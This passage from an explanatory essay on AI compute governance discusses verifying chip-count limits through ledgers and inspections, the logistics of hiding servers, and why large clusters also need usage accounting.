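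Inspectors acting on a tip would have to arrive before the operator moved the chips. At eight chips per server, 50,000 chips would fill 6,250 servers. Each server weighs about 130 kg, so together they would weigh more than 800 tonnes. Removing them would take time, and satellites might detect the removal or employees might notice it. If the servers were already gone, inspectors might find only a large empty hall with enough cooling to raise suspicion.

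### Could a good ledger replace usage accounting?

If an agreement only limited how many chips a country or company could own, a sound ledger would be enough to check it. Inspectors would count the chips and look for unlisted ones, without needing to see code or measure utilization. The limit would have to be in units of computing power, since newer chips do more. By Epoch AI's median estimates, for example, each smuggled chip had the computing power of about 1.4 H100s.

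A low enough limit on how many chips someone owns can also limit how much training they do. Even at 90% utilization, 350 chips like those in the invented cluster would perform slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If an auditor were sure that an owner had no more than 350 such chips and no access to anyone else's, the auditor could rule out a run of that size within a year without checking how the chips were used. Most small owners would then not need usage accounting, but the auditor would still have to watch for owners who pooled their chips or continued a run for several years.

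An inventory of chips isn't enough for large owners, because the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days. Every chip could be on the ledger, in the right building and in working order while the cluster trained a forbidden model. An inventory also isn't enough to enforce a rule that allows inference but not training, or one that restricts which customers can rent the chips. The November rule on remote access is of this kind, so regulators will need records of who used the chips and how much.
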